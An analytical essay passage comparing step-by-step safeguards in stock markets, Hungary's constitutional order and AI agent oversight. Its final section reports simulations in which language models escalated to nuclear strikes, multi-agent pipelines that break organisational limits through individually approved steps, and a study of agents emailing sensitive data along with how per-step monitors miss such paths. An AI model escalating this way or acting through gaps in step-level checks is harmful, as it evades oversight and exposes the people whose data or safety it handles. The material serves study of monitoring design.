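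It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices on their screens looked wrong, and returned once they knew why. The labels appeared shortly after the CME's pause, so it is hard to separate the two effects using records from one afternoon. The pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence on the delayed reports preliminary.

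The pause also covered only futures. Accenture reached one cent more than three minutes after E-mini trading had resumed.

### The rules since 2010

American exchanges already had a rule, known as a circuit breaker, for halting the whole stock market. They adopted it in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell more than 20 percent in one day the previous October. By 2010 it had operated only once, in 1997, and the crash of 6 May was not deep enough to trigger it.

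The exchanges tightened the rule in 2012. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the new version. If the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. The crash of 2010 would have crossed the 7 percent threshold.

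A plan called Limit Up–Limit Down sets price bands for individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller companies and at certain times. If a share is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, its trading pauses for five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38 until the average moves, so it can't fall to one cent in three minutes.

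A price band is a step rule: it forbids trades at prices outside a published limit, so anyone can apply it by comparing the two. Because its baseline moves, a share can still lose half its value in an afternoon, but only gradually enough for buyers to respond. The market-wide halts limit the total fall because they measure it from a fixed baseline, the previous day's close.

The futures exchange still uses pauses of a few seconds in which traders can enter, modify or cancel orders (CME Group, *Velocity Logic*). Since October 2020, it has also reopened its share index futures five minutes before the stock market resumes after a 15-minute halt, to give share traders a reference price.

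### Four halts in March 2020

The market-wide halts had their first real test when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, against the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | down 5.2% |

On 16 March, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the shares in the index had started trading. On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted, but it did not reach the 13 percent threshold on any of them.

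The working group concluded that the halts operated as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges similarly found from detailed trading data that selling pressure eased, on average, after the halts. Both bodies have an interest in that conclusion, since the working group consisted of exchanges and large financial firms and the federation represents exchanges. But it is plausible, because nothing like the trades at one cent happened again.

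Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts of March 2020 were needed. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he says that the data showed no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as it neared the thresholds, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. In 2010, buyers who had a moment to look could see that there was no reason for the fall, whereas in March 2020 the pandemic was a good reason for it, and a 15-minute halt did not change that.

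### China's four-day circuit breaker

China proposed a circuit breaker in September 2015, after the main Shanghai index fell more than 40 percent that summer. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, the rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent move.

The rule took effect on Monday, 4 January 2016, and the market fell through both limits that day. It did so again on Thursday, when the session lasted only 29 minutes, including the 15-minute halt, according to Business Insider's *China's stock market won't be halted anymore*. The government suspended the rule that night. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) describes it as the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets.

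China's securities regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as the index nears a limit and so push it there faster, according to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*. Suppose an investor may need cash tomorrow and expects to get 5 percent less for his shares if the market closes before he can sell. If he thinks the chance of a closure is 20 percent, he should accept up to 1 percent less to sell now, and if he thinks it is 80 percent, up to 4 percent less. His sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives other investors more reason to sell quickly.

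*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives the magnet effect from a mathematical model in which investors know that a halt will trap them in their holdings. In E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, as the model predicts, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely, and trading increased as the market approached a threshold. These results don't prove the effect, because a market that has fallen far enough to approach a threshold is usually in trouble for other reasons.

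Other evidence is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to trade. Researchers also disagree about whether there was a magnet effect in the Chinese episode. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds one, but it comes from a small group of shares that were approaching their upper price limits. The Chinese regulator said that the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump, and Chinese shares had been under pressure for weeks. The rule probably worsened that week's fall, but nobody can say by how much.

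Its design gave people good reason to hurry, because once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of about 2 percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, the second threshold is 6 points below the first, and reaching it stops trading for only another quarter of an hour. Chinese share prices also fluctuate more, so a fall of 5 percent is less exceptional there. Chen advises setting the threshold according to how much a market normally moves, but China did the reverse by choosing a tighter one than the Americans had.

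The CME's pause in 2010 gave traders almost no reason to rush to sell before it began, because being unable to sell for five seconds harms an investor very little. The trigger was also hard to predict, because it depended on whether the waiting orders could absorb the next few sales, not on how far the index had fallen that day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports this kind of design with a model in which triggering a halt by volatility instead of at a set price weakens the magnet effect.

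A short delay can therefore stop a feedback loop without forbidding any of the trades in it, as long as traders have little to fear from the delay. If they can see the delay coming and it will trap them, they have a reason to take the harmful step sooner. The American working group considered lowering its first threshold from 7 percent to 5 percent, the same as China's, but decided against it because the industry had had bad experiences with triggers that were too low.

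## Hungary after 2010: a constitutional system assembled from rules used elsewhere

In April 2010, Fidesz, the nationalist party led by Viktor Orbán, won 53 percent of Hungary's party-list vote and 68 percent of the seats in its single-chamber parliament. Two-thirds of the seats were enough to change the constitution, so Fidesz could rewrite every safeguard in it. A stock exchange's circuit breaker, by contrast, works partly because traders can't rewrite it while prices are falling. Within three years of the election, Hungary had a new constitution and more than 400 new laws.

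Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton professor who has studied Hungary for decades, called Hungary's post-2010 constitutional system a "Frankenstate", most prominently in *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013). The name refers to Frankenstein's monster, which was made from parts of other bodies, because on her account Orbán built his state from parts of other democracies. In *Not Your Father's Authoritarianism* (2013), she wrote, "No one part is objectionable; the horror emerges from the combinations."

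She also criticized the way outsiders judge governments. A reviewer with a checklist asks separately whether a country has contested elections, a parliament, courts and so on. He can't fail a country for having few serious parties or no independent ombudsman, because some good democracies have one of these features. But a country with one strong party, one chamber of parliament and no independent watchdogs has very little to restrain its government.

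### Four rules and what they do together

The rule on electoral districts has the clearest foreign model. Fidesz cut the number of seats in parliament roughly in half, so it had to redraw every district, and the new ones varied in size by up to 25 percent. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommends no more than 10 percent. But Scheppele points out in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* that Germany also tolerates 25 percent. Unequal districts do little harm there because half the members of parliament come from party lists, and those seats are allocated to bring each party's total into line with its share of the vote.

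Hungary copied the tolerance but did not use its list seats to correct for it. Instead, it borrowed "winner compensation" from Italy, which gives parties a bonus on the list for districts they have already won. If a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, his party can add roughly that many votes to its national list total. According to Scheppele, this made the system one of the most disproportionate in Europe.

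Some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some urban ones as many as 90,000, according to Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026). If those figures are right, the German precedent doesn't cover this three-to-one ratio, because two districts within 25 percent of the average can differ by a ratio of at most five to three.

Fidesz also changed how Hungary chose the judges of its Constitutional Court, which had been the main check on governments since 1989. Under the new procedure, Fidesz's votes alone were enough to elect a judge. The party enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15, which gave it four more places to fill, and in 2012 it ended the court's power to review almost any law without waiting for a concrete dispute.

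The nearest counterpart is again Germany, whose parliament also elects constitutional judges by a two-thirds majority. No German party comes close to holding two-thirds of the seats, so the parties have to agree on candidates. In Hungary, one party could meet a two-thirds requirement on its own.

Long terms of office are a standard way to protect officials from the government of the day. The head of GAO, the American audit agency, serves for 15 years. Fidesz lengthened the terms of the people who ran the audit office, the public prosecutor's office, the media board and several other watchdogs, and said that this strengthened them. But it had first removed those who weren't loyal, so the long terms protected its own appointees from whoever won a later election. When Fidesz finally lost in April 2026, the new parliament's term ran until 2030. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's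 Democracy?*, lists when the terms of some of Orbán's appointees were due to end:

| Office | End of term |
|---|---|
| Chair of the budget council | 2029 |
| President of the Supreme Court | 2030 |
| President of the media regulator | 2030 |
| Governor of the central bank | 2031 |
| Head of the state audit office | 2034 |
| President of the Constitutional Court | 2037 |

Budget councils are common in Europe, although most can only advise. Hungary's has three members, and parliament can't pass a budget without the council's consent. Under the constitution, the president can also dissolve parliament and call an election if it hasn't passed the budget by 31 March. Israel's parliament dissolves automatically if it misses a similar deadline.

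These provisions all have a respectable purpose. The veto restrains borrowing, and the deadline prevents a long deadlock. But an opposition party could win an election while the council's members and the president are all Fidesz appointees. Two members of the council could then veto the budget at the end of March, which would let the president dismiss a parliament that voters chose less than a year earlier.

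Hungary still had separate institutions to make laws, review them, audit spending and prosecute corruption, but one party had chosen the people who ran all of them. That party had the same kind of advantage as the clerk who could add a supplier, approve its invoice and pay it.

### The government's reply

Orbán's government had a serious answer to all this. Fidesz had won a free election by a wide margin, under a constitution that allowed two-thirds of parliament to change anything, and it passed its laws with the required votes. When critics attacked a rule, the government could usually name another democracy that had it, such as Germany. The critics then had to say that Germany was wrong too or explain why Hungary couldn't do the same. Hungarian legislators also had no published list of forbidden combinations to consult. Objecting to a rule in Hungary but accepting it in Germany raised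 the obvious suspicion that the critics simply disliked the Hungarian government.

Critics also complained that one party had written the new constitution alone. Fidesz replied that the other parties had excluded themselves by boycotting the process, according to Eurozine's *The decline of liberal democracy in Europe's midst*. Voters then re-elected Fidesz in 2014, 2018 and 2022.

Some of those who disputed Scheppele's account were not partisans. In *Comments on Kim Lane Scheppele's Testimony*, János Zlinszky (2013), who described himself as "not a blind supporter" of the government, accused her of misleading her audience, partly by omission. In *Continuity with Deficiencies*, the constitutional lawyers Jakab and Sonnevend (2013) found faults in the new constitution but stressed how much of the previous democratic one it kept.

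The claim that Fidesz acted lawfully is mostly true. Parliament adopted the new constitution under the amendment rules of the old one, according to *The rise and fall of constitutionalism in Hungary* (2018). But a provision added in 1994 required a four-fifths majority to decide how to prepare a new constitution. Fidesz didn't have four-fifths, so it first used its two-thirds majority to repeal that provision. When the Constitutional Court ruled against the government, parliament either amended the constitution to nullify the decision or further reduced the court's jurisdiction. A party that can do this can make almost anything lawful, so the lawfulness of its acts is weak evidence that they are acceptable.

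The rules do have foreign counterparts, but the comparison leaves out the conditions under which those counterparts operate. Germany corrects for its unequal districts, and its two-thirds rule applies where several parties must share the votes. This objection doesn't depend on which party benefits in Hungary. The government's case is weaker for the budget council, because a veto over the whole budget is unusual even on its own.

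A reviewer could improve the checklist by asking, for each office that can block the government, who can appoint and dismiss its holder without anyone else's consent. If the answer is the same party every time, something is wrong. But Hungary would have failed this test on the night of the 2010 election, before Fidesz had passed any laws, because the old constitution already let any party with two-thirds of the seats replace all of these officeholders. Part of the danger was therefore in the system Orbán inherited.

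The accusation of bias is harder to settle by argument. The natural test is whether the critics would object if a party they preferred did the same things, and in 2026 they had a chance to show whether they would.

### One provision at a time

The European Union, which Hungary had joined in 2004, could not simply declare the new system undemocratic. Its usual tool is the infringement action, in which the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks the Court of Justice to rule that a member state has broken EU law. If the state ignores the ruling, the Court can impose fines. But the Commission has to identify an obligation the state has breached, and EU law doesn't prescribe how many judges a constitutional court should have or how long an auditor should serve.

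In 2012, the Commission brought actions over three Hungarian provisions that fell under EU law. According to Bonelli (2022), in *Infringement Actions 2.0*, they concerned the central bank, the removal of the data protection supervisor, and the retirement of judges. José Manuel Barroso, the Commission's president, regarded the broader condition of Hungarian democracy as a political matter for other EU institutions. Bonelli finds this understandable, because the Commission was on firmer ground enforcing a concrete rule than it would have been assessing a country's whole constitution against standards that were still poorly defined.

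Hungary suddenly lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which removed much of the judiciary's leadership. A separate reform let the head of a new judicial office, a Fidesz appointee, assign any case to any court, supposedly to reduce backlogs. The European Commission at first expressed concern about the independence of the courts, but the case it eventually brought was only about age discrimination in employment.

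The Commission won its case in November 2012. Hungary then offered the judges compensation or reinstatement, but did not guarantee them their old positions. Scheppele expected those who returned to get routine cases of no interest to Fidesz. The Commission claimed full success, although its victory had corrected only one step and left Fidesz's appointees in charge of the courts.

A later case from Poland suggests that a different legal argument would have achieved more. In 2018, Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. By then the Court of Justice had held that the EU treaty requires member states to keep their courts independent, so the Commission could base its case directly on judicial independence. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to let the judges stay in their positions while it considered the case, which prevented a full takeover of the Supreme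 Court for a time. The dispute continued because the Polish government found other ways to discipline judges and defied some of the Court of Justice's later orders.

### Bundling the breaches

Scheppele and others have proposed a systemic infringement action. The Commission would combine many breaches into one case and argue that together they violate Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the Union's founding values, including democracy and the rule of law. A government that lost would have to repair the whole pattern, and compensating some retired judges would not be enough. The idea resembles the composite act in international law, except that a standing court could attach fines to its judgment.

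Supporters were also frustrated with the alternative, Article 7 of the treaty, which allows the other governments to suspend a member's voting rights. Río Santos (2026) notes in *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* that the proceedings against Hungary and Poland never came near sanctions. Bonelli wants the Commission to use infringement actions more boldly than it did in 2012, but he resists the broadest proposals, which would turn these actions into a general tool for defending democracy.

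On 21 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a 2021 Hungarian law that restricted content about homosexuality and gender reassignment. The government had presented the law as child protection. The Court held that it broke EU rules on services and data protection and violated several fundamental rights. For the first time, the Court also found a separate breach of Article 2. According to its press release, *Values of the European Union* (2026), the provisions were "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures" that violated people's rights in a manifest and particularly serious way.

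The Court set a high threshold. Breaches of several fundamental rights may indicate a breach of Article 2, but they don't establish one. Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court, argues in SIEPS's *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU* that a breach of Article 2 differs in scale, and that only Article 2 allows judges to see the individual measures as parts of a single strategy. Río Santos identifies three features that together made the law meet the threshold: it applied the same discriminatory premise in four sectors, that premise had no scientific basis, and the law's title associated gay and transgender people with paedophiles. It is not known whether two of the three would have been enough.

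The Court has now judged a series of measures as a whole, but they all came from one law, and the Court had already found them unlawful under other rules. A Frankenstate, by contrast, consists of an electoral law, a court law and a budget law that might each survive review. The Court has not yet held that lawful parts can together breach Article 2. Rossi thinks Article 2 might in theory reach a member state that suspended or grossly violated its electoral rules, even where no other EU law applied, but she finds it hard to imagine a case that relied on Article 2 alone.

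Some lawyers think the Court has already gone too far. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that whether judges should enforce Article 2 on its own is a political question about their role that the treaty's wording can't answer. *European Frankenstein Constitutionalism* (2024) turned Scheppele's metaphor against the Court, describing its Article 2 case law as an assembly of parts from different origins that functions superficially but destroys the integrity of the whole. This is a fair warning, because a court that decides which combinations of rules are unacceptable needs some limit on its own discretion.

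The judgment also came late, almost five years after Hungary passed the law and nine days after Orbán lost the election.

### The election of April 2026

On 12 April 2026, the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, according to ECPS's *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*. Magyar, a lawyer, had spent some twenty years in Fidesz and understood its electoral system. Rural votes counted for more, so he spent two years campaigning in about 700 rural places, and Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts. The party received 53 percent of the vote and 71 percent of the seats, Scheppele says in the July 2026 Democracy Paradox interview *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy*.

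Fidesz had won almost the same share of seats with the same share of the vote in 2010, before it changed the electoral law, so a large bonus for the winner was not new. Orbán's changes made it possible to win two-thirds of the seats with less than half the vote, if the votes were in the right places. But the law couldn't reserve the bonus for Fidesz, and once another party won the countryside, that party received the extra seats.

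Orbán's appointees remained in office after Magyar's victory. Magyar called on the president, the chief prosecutor and the heads of the highest courts to resign, but they refused. Fidesz had chosen all fifteen constitutional judges, and only five had terms ending within four years. Scheppele warned that the budget council could bring the government down as early as March 2027.

Tisza then used its two-thirds majority as Fidesz had. A first constitutional amendment limited prime ministers to a lifetime total of eight years in office, which bars Orbán, who has served twenty, and will eventually bar Magyar. On 13 July, parliament passed another amendment, which removed President Tamás Sulyok. It also lowered the judges' retirement age, which removed four members of the Constitutional Court, including its president. The vote was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting it (Šaravanja, 2026, *Mađarski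 parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). The amendment also let ordinary majorities change many laws that had required two-thirds.

Sulyok signed the amendment and stepped down, saying that respect for the letter of the law left him no choice (The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026)). Many observers had expected him to refer his removal to the Constitutional Court instead. HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026) reported that two weeks after the vote, parliament elected Tisza's candidate to the Constitutional Court in a hurried procedure that critics compared to Orbán's methods.

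This tested whether the critics of Fidesz were biased, and they divided. Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, objected that parliament was dismissing the president without due process, so at least some critics hold both governments to the same standard. Scheppele concedes that removing officials mid-term violates the rule of law, but she defends it on the grounds that new governments which leave the old appointees in place can't change enough to prevent a relapse. She cites research finding that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from such a period in the past thirty years suffered another within five years. That figure doesn't show that quicker dismissals would have prevented the relapses.

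Fidesz could fairly reply that Scheppele now accepts from Magyar a step she condemned when Orbán took it. Her best answer is that the same step can belong to different paths. To judge which path Hungary is on, she wants to see whether Magyar's party chooses a president who is above party politics, changes the electoral law so that two-thirds majorities become rare, and lets others help draft the new constitution he has promised. Anyone can check these things, whichever party they favour, but nobody could in July, when parliament had to decide on the dismissals.

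### Whether any check remained

In 2013, Scheppele wrote that rulers of this new kind "can reign forever" and that their challengers faced "hopeless odds". The 2026 election refutes that. Elections were still a check on Fidesz, even though it had written the rules for itself and controlled most of the media, and the security services had infiltrated its opponent's campaign. The poor economy helped the opposition, with inflation near 20 percent for a time after the pandemic.

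Some checks also survived outside Hungary, in institutions whose leaders Fidesz could not replace. The EU had withheld funds since December 2022, which worsened the government's financial troubles. When Orbán's prosecutor tried to charge Magyar with throwing somebody's phone into the Danube, the European Parliament refused to lift his immunity.

Scheppele's more careful predictions from 2013 have held up better. She also expected that elections would continue, and that an opposition party that won one would find Fidesz loyalists in every office whose approval it needed, which is what Magyar found. No institution within Hungary had been able to restrain Orbán between elections for more than a decade, and voters took sixteen years to remove him.

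Even then, a narrower victory might have changed little. Jakab and Sonnevend warned in 2013 that Hungary risked a constitutional crisis whenever its government lacked the votes to amend the constitution. With 120 seats, Magyar could have become prime minister, but he could not have removed the president or the judges, and he would have needed the budget council's consent every March to stay in office. He avoided these constraints because he won 141 seats, more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority.

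The rule that let Orbán assemble the system has therefore let Magyar start taking it apart, and the next party that wins 133 seats will be able to use it too. Scheppele would like the new constitution to include more obstacles, perhaps a second chamber of parliament or stronger local governments, so that a single election can no longer give one party control of every safeguard. Magyar's party would have to give up some of its own power to create these obstacles.

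## AI agents whose every step passes its check

The officials who assessed Hungary one provision at a time could have considered the provisions' combined effect, but much of the software that supervises AI agents can't do the same for an agent's steps because it is given only one step. An agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that carries out a task by itself over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages.

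Hiranya Peiris, a professor of astrophysics at Cambridge, argues in *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that safety rules for AI models have a serious gap. Peiris says the rules govern each action but "Nothing governs the path", so a model can reach a dangerous result through steps that its rules allow.

Her main example is a set of simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. The study doesn't support her account of it. She writes that the researchers didn't instruct the models to escalate, that the models' safety rules worked as designed, and that "no move was by itself concerning". If her account were right, this would be a very clear case of an unacceptable whole made of acceptable steps.

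### Payne's war games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for a total of 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the opponent's choice. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a limited nuclear strike and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

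In 20 of the 21 games, at least one model reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In 16 games, at least one model reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, such as threatening to destroy cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

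Payne's 95 percent rate of nuclear use may be somewhat too high, because it counts every action from a limited strike upwards as tactical use, including two that are only threats. Full-scale nuclear war occurred in three games, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and the simulation's random accidents, which represent miscommunication or technical failure, escalated it to full-scale war. A forum post on this point is titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

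Even so, the models used or threatened to use nuclear weapons very readily. But it's doubtful that each of their moves was acceptable on its own. States don't use nuclear weapons in normal operations, and none has used one in war since 1945. Payne reports that all three models treated the first use of a nuclear weapon as different in kind from anything conventional. The options also had plain descriptions, so a simple step rule could have forbidden choosing a nuclear strike.

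The models' rules may well have allowed the move because it was only a game, in which a nuclear strike does no more harm than taking a bishop in chess. But then the whole game was harmless too. The steps and the path are both acceptable if we judge the game as fiction, and both unacceptable if we judge it as though it were real. Peiris can find the steps acceptable and the path unacceptable only by judging the steps as fiction and the path as real.

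Her argument works better for actions short of nuclear use. States do recall ambassadors, hold military exercises and send patrols across disputed borders, and the models generally climbed through intermediate actions like these. Stopping them at that stage would have required judging where the actions were heading. Under a deadline, though, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes jumped from conventional fighting to the most extreme nuclear options, and in those cases the earlier steps would have given little warning.

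Each player saw what its opponent had recently announced and done, but this record could also mislead. In two games with deadlines, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 habitually made threats it didn't fully carry out, and predicted that it would hold back again. GPT-5.2 then took the actions that ended in full-scale war.

The simulation's design also encouraged escalation. A computer program worked out the result of each turn (Peiris mentions a human referee). The player who chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, so any concession was likely to lose ground. A lead of five points won the game. The models were not told to escalate in every game, but in one scenario they read that success "requires decisive nuclear action" and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read that "all options must be considered"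 when the alternative was national destruction.

In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay says such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. He runs his own simulations of more concrete situations, such as a US-China war over Taiwan. The models do use nuclear weapons, usually when they are about to lose a regional war, but the strikes tend to be limited and escalation often stops short of an all-out exchange.

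Payne's most useful result is that GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical use in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, a tester who had watched only the open-ended games would have thought the model much more cautious than it was. The result is a good reason to test models in varied conditions, but it doesn't show that harmless steps added up to a harmful path.

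How models behave in these games matters because some already have a role in military planning. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but added that models already advise human strategists. A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear use doesn't cover the advice they get from models.

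### Limits that a single check can't apply

Office work provides better examples than nuclear war because its steps really are routine. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which every component works correctly and every step satisfies the rule that applies to it, but the whole run breaks a rule of the organisation. Most of the paper's authors work for a company in this business, so they have an interest in showing that existing safeguards fall short, but anyone can check their main argument with simple arithmetic.

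One of their examples is an insurer that requires a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. Documents arrive one at a time, and a different agent handles each stage. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so an agent finds that the applicant is below the limit and sends the application to be quoted automatically. Another agent, which has no rule about manager review, then reads a second document with a valid claim for another $75,000. The total is now $285,000, but the check has already run and the agent that applied the limit never sees the second claim, so the insurer issues a quote that no manager has seen.

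In another example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 on an item without approval, and up to $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90, each under the item limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. The amounts add up like the clerk's six payments of $9,000, except that nobody has to be dodging the limit. People can also deliberately split a harmful request into parts that each look innocent, but Kurady and colleagues are interested in unintended violations.

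They argue that no improvement in step checks could catch such cases. Suppose a checker sees only the current purchase. The first $90 purchase of the day and the third look the same, so it must approve both or reject both. But the first is within the daily limit and the third isn't, so the checker will be wrong about one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem, because it still wouldn't see the earlier purchases.

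The argument is sound, but it applies only to checks that don't include the history. If the checker receives the day's spending so far, which is $180 before the third purchase, it can add $90 and refuse. Kurady and colleagues would call that a check on the whole sequence, since it relies on what happened earlier. That usage is reasonable, but it makes the practical conclusion rather modest. An organisation with this problem needs to keep a running total and show it to whoever or whatever approves the next purchase.

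The insurer might run its check last. Kurady and colleagues accept that this works for a single quantity, but they say an insurer may also have limits on premiums and on its total exposure, and because these figures become final at different steps, no single point in the process is late enough to check them all. This isn't very convincing where a process has a definite end. The insurer commits itself when it issues the quote, so a check just before that could cover every total. Their own remedy, recomputing the losses before the insurer commits, is much the same.

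Their objection is stronger for the purchasing agent because each purchase commits the company. The $270 would already be spent by the time of an end-of-day check.

### Where the quantity changes

Kurady and colleagues also find that the right repair depends on where the guarded quantity (the number or fact the rule depends on) changes. In the insurance example, the losses change after the check, so the insurer should repeat its existing check. Repeating the purchasing agent's check would not help, because each $90 purchase would pass the $100 limit again. No existing check covers the total, which grows across separate purchases, so the company has to add one.

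Agents can also change the quantity before it is checked. Suppose the insurer wants any application with three or more irregularities to go to someone more senior, and its software finds four. One agent decides that two addresses refer to the same building. Another decides that a recorded loss is a duplicate, and a third that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. The count drops to one, and the application goes through without senior review. Checking the final count again would give the same answer, so the insurer has to recount the irregularities from the original documents.

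The paper argues that no agent is to blame here, because the second removal takes the count below three, and which agent makes it depends only on the order in which they run. But it also says that correcting a genuine error isn't a violation. If the addresses really were the same and the loss was a duplicate, there were only ever two irregularities, and the policy never required a senior review. Whether anything went wrong therefore depends on the individual steps, specifically on whether the agents judged those two items correctly.

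Their last example is a form of baseline drift. Each agent summarises the previous agent's summary, and a checker confirms that the new summary is faithful to the one before. The original application contains five important facts, including pending litigation and an earlier loss that is still under investigation. Only one of the five reaches the human reviewer, who approves an application he would have referred if he had seen the full file. However careful he is, he can't recover what the summaries left out. The insurer has to keep the original and decide from that, which the authors admit may cost nearly as much as deciding without automation.

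These examples are all invented, and Kurady and colleagues report no tests of their proposed detector, but they do list its weaknesses. It can't count evidence that an agent has deleted. It also can't total someone's purchases across accounts that nobody has linked, which is a version of Kerr's question about what to count together. And if the detector and the agents it supervises are both language models that reason similarly, they may make the same mistake about what is too small to matter.

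### How often agents reach a violation

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) studied combinations of steps, such as an agent reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the company. They had Claude Sonnet, a language model, perform 40 tasks in a simulated computer system, most of them several times, for a total of 357 runs.

After each step, the run was rated by the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Together these ratings put the run at one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run was classed as violated if the agent had read sensitive data, used the network, and done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

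They then modeled the runs as a Markov chain, in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present level, not on how the run got there. "Violated" is an absorbing state, meaning a run that enters it can't leave, because nobody can take back a sent email.

Averaged over all the tasks, a run at the mild level had a 74 percent chance of staying there at the next step, a 13 percent chance of moving up to elevated, and a 13 percent chance of going straight to a violation. An elevated run had a 7 percent chance of going straight to a violation. So a mild run could reach a violation within two steps in three ways:

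- It violates at once: 13 percent.
- It stays mild and then violates: 0.74 × 0.13, or 9.6 percent.
- It becomes elevated and then violates: 0.13 × 0.07, or 0.9 percent.

These add up to 23.5 percent. Within five steps, the figure was 46 percent.

That average hides an enormous difference between types of task.

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
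| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

In the communication tasks, a run that had reached the mild level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In the two technical categories, the chance was below 5 percent whatever level a run had reached.

The 100 percent violation rate for communication tasks probably overstates how badly the agents behaved, because the ratings depended mainly on which tools and files an agent used rather than on what it wrote. An agent that read client records, removed everything confidential and emailed a harmless summary could still be counted as committing a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the rate. Since communication tasks require sending messages, the rate partly reflects how often those tasks involve sensitive files.

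Their most alarming result is that every agent left unsupervised will eventually commit a violation. This follows from how they built the model. A run can't return to a safer level, it can get worse from any level, and the chain has no state for a finished task. A critical run has a 7 percent chance of a violation at each step. This small risk repeats with no limit on the number of steps, and the run's chance of avoiding a violation falls to 48 percent after ten steps and 3 percent after fifty.

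Real agents stop when they finish their work. The runs averaged about eight steps and never exceeded 25, and 171 of the 357 ended without a violation. If a critical run also had a 20 percent chance of finishing at each step, its chance of ever committing a violation would be about 26 percent instead of 100 percent. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that the result applies only to agents that operate indefinitely without supervision.

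A monitor built from the chain raises an alarm when the chance of a violation in the next few steps gets too high. In a test on 72 runs, it caught 94.7 percent of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6 percent of the violations, with false alarms on 38.2 percent of the safe runs. When given the three most recent actions, the same model caught slightly more violations, 57.9 percent, but its false alarm rate rose to 47.1 percent.

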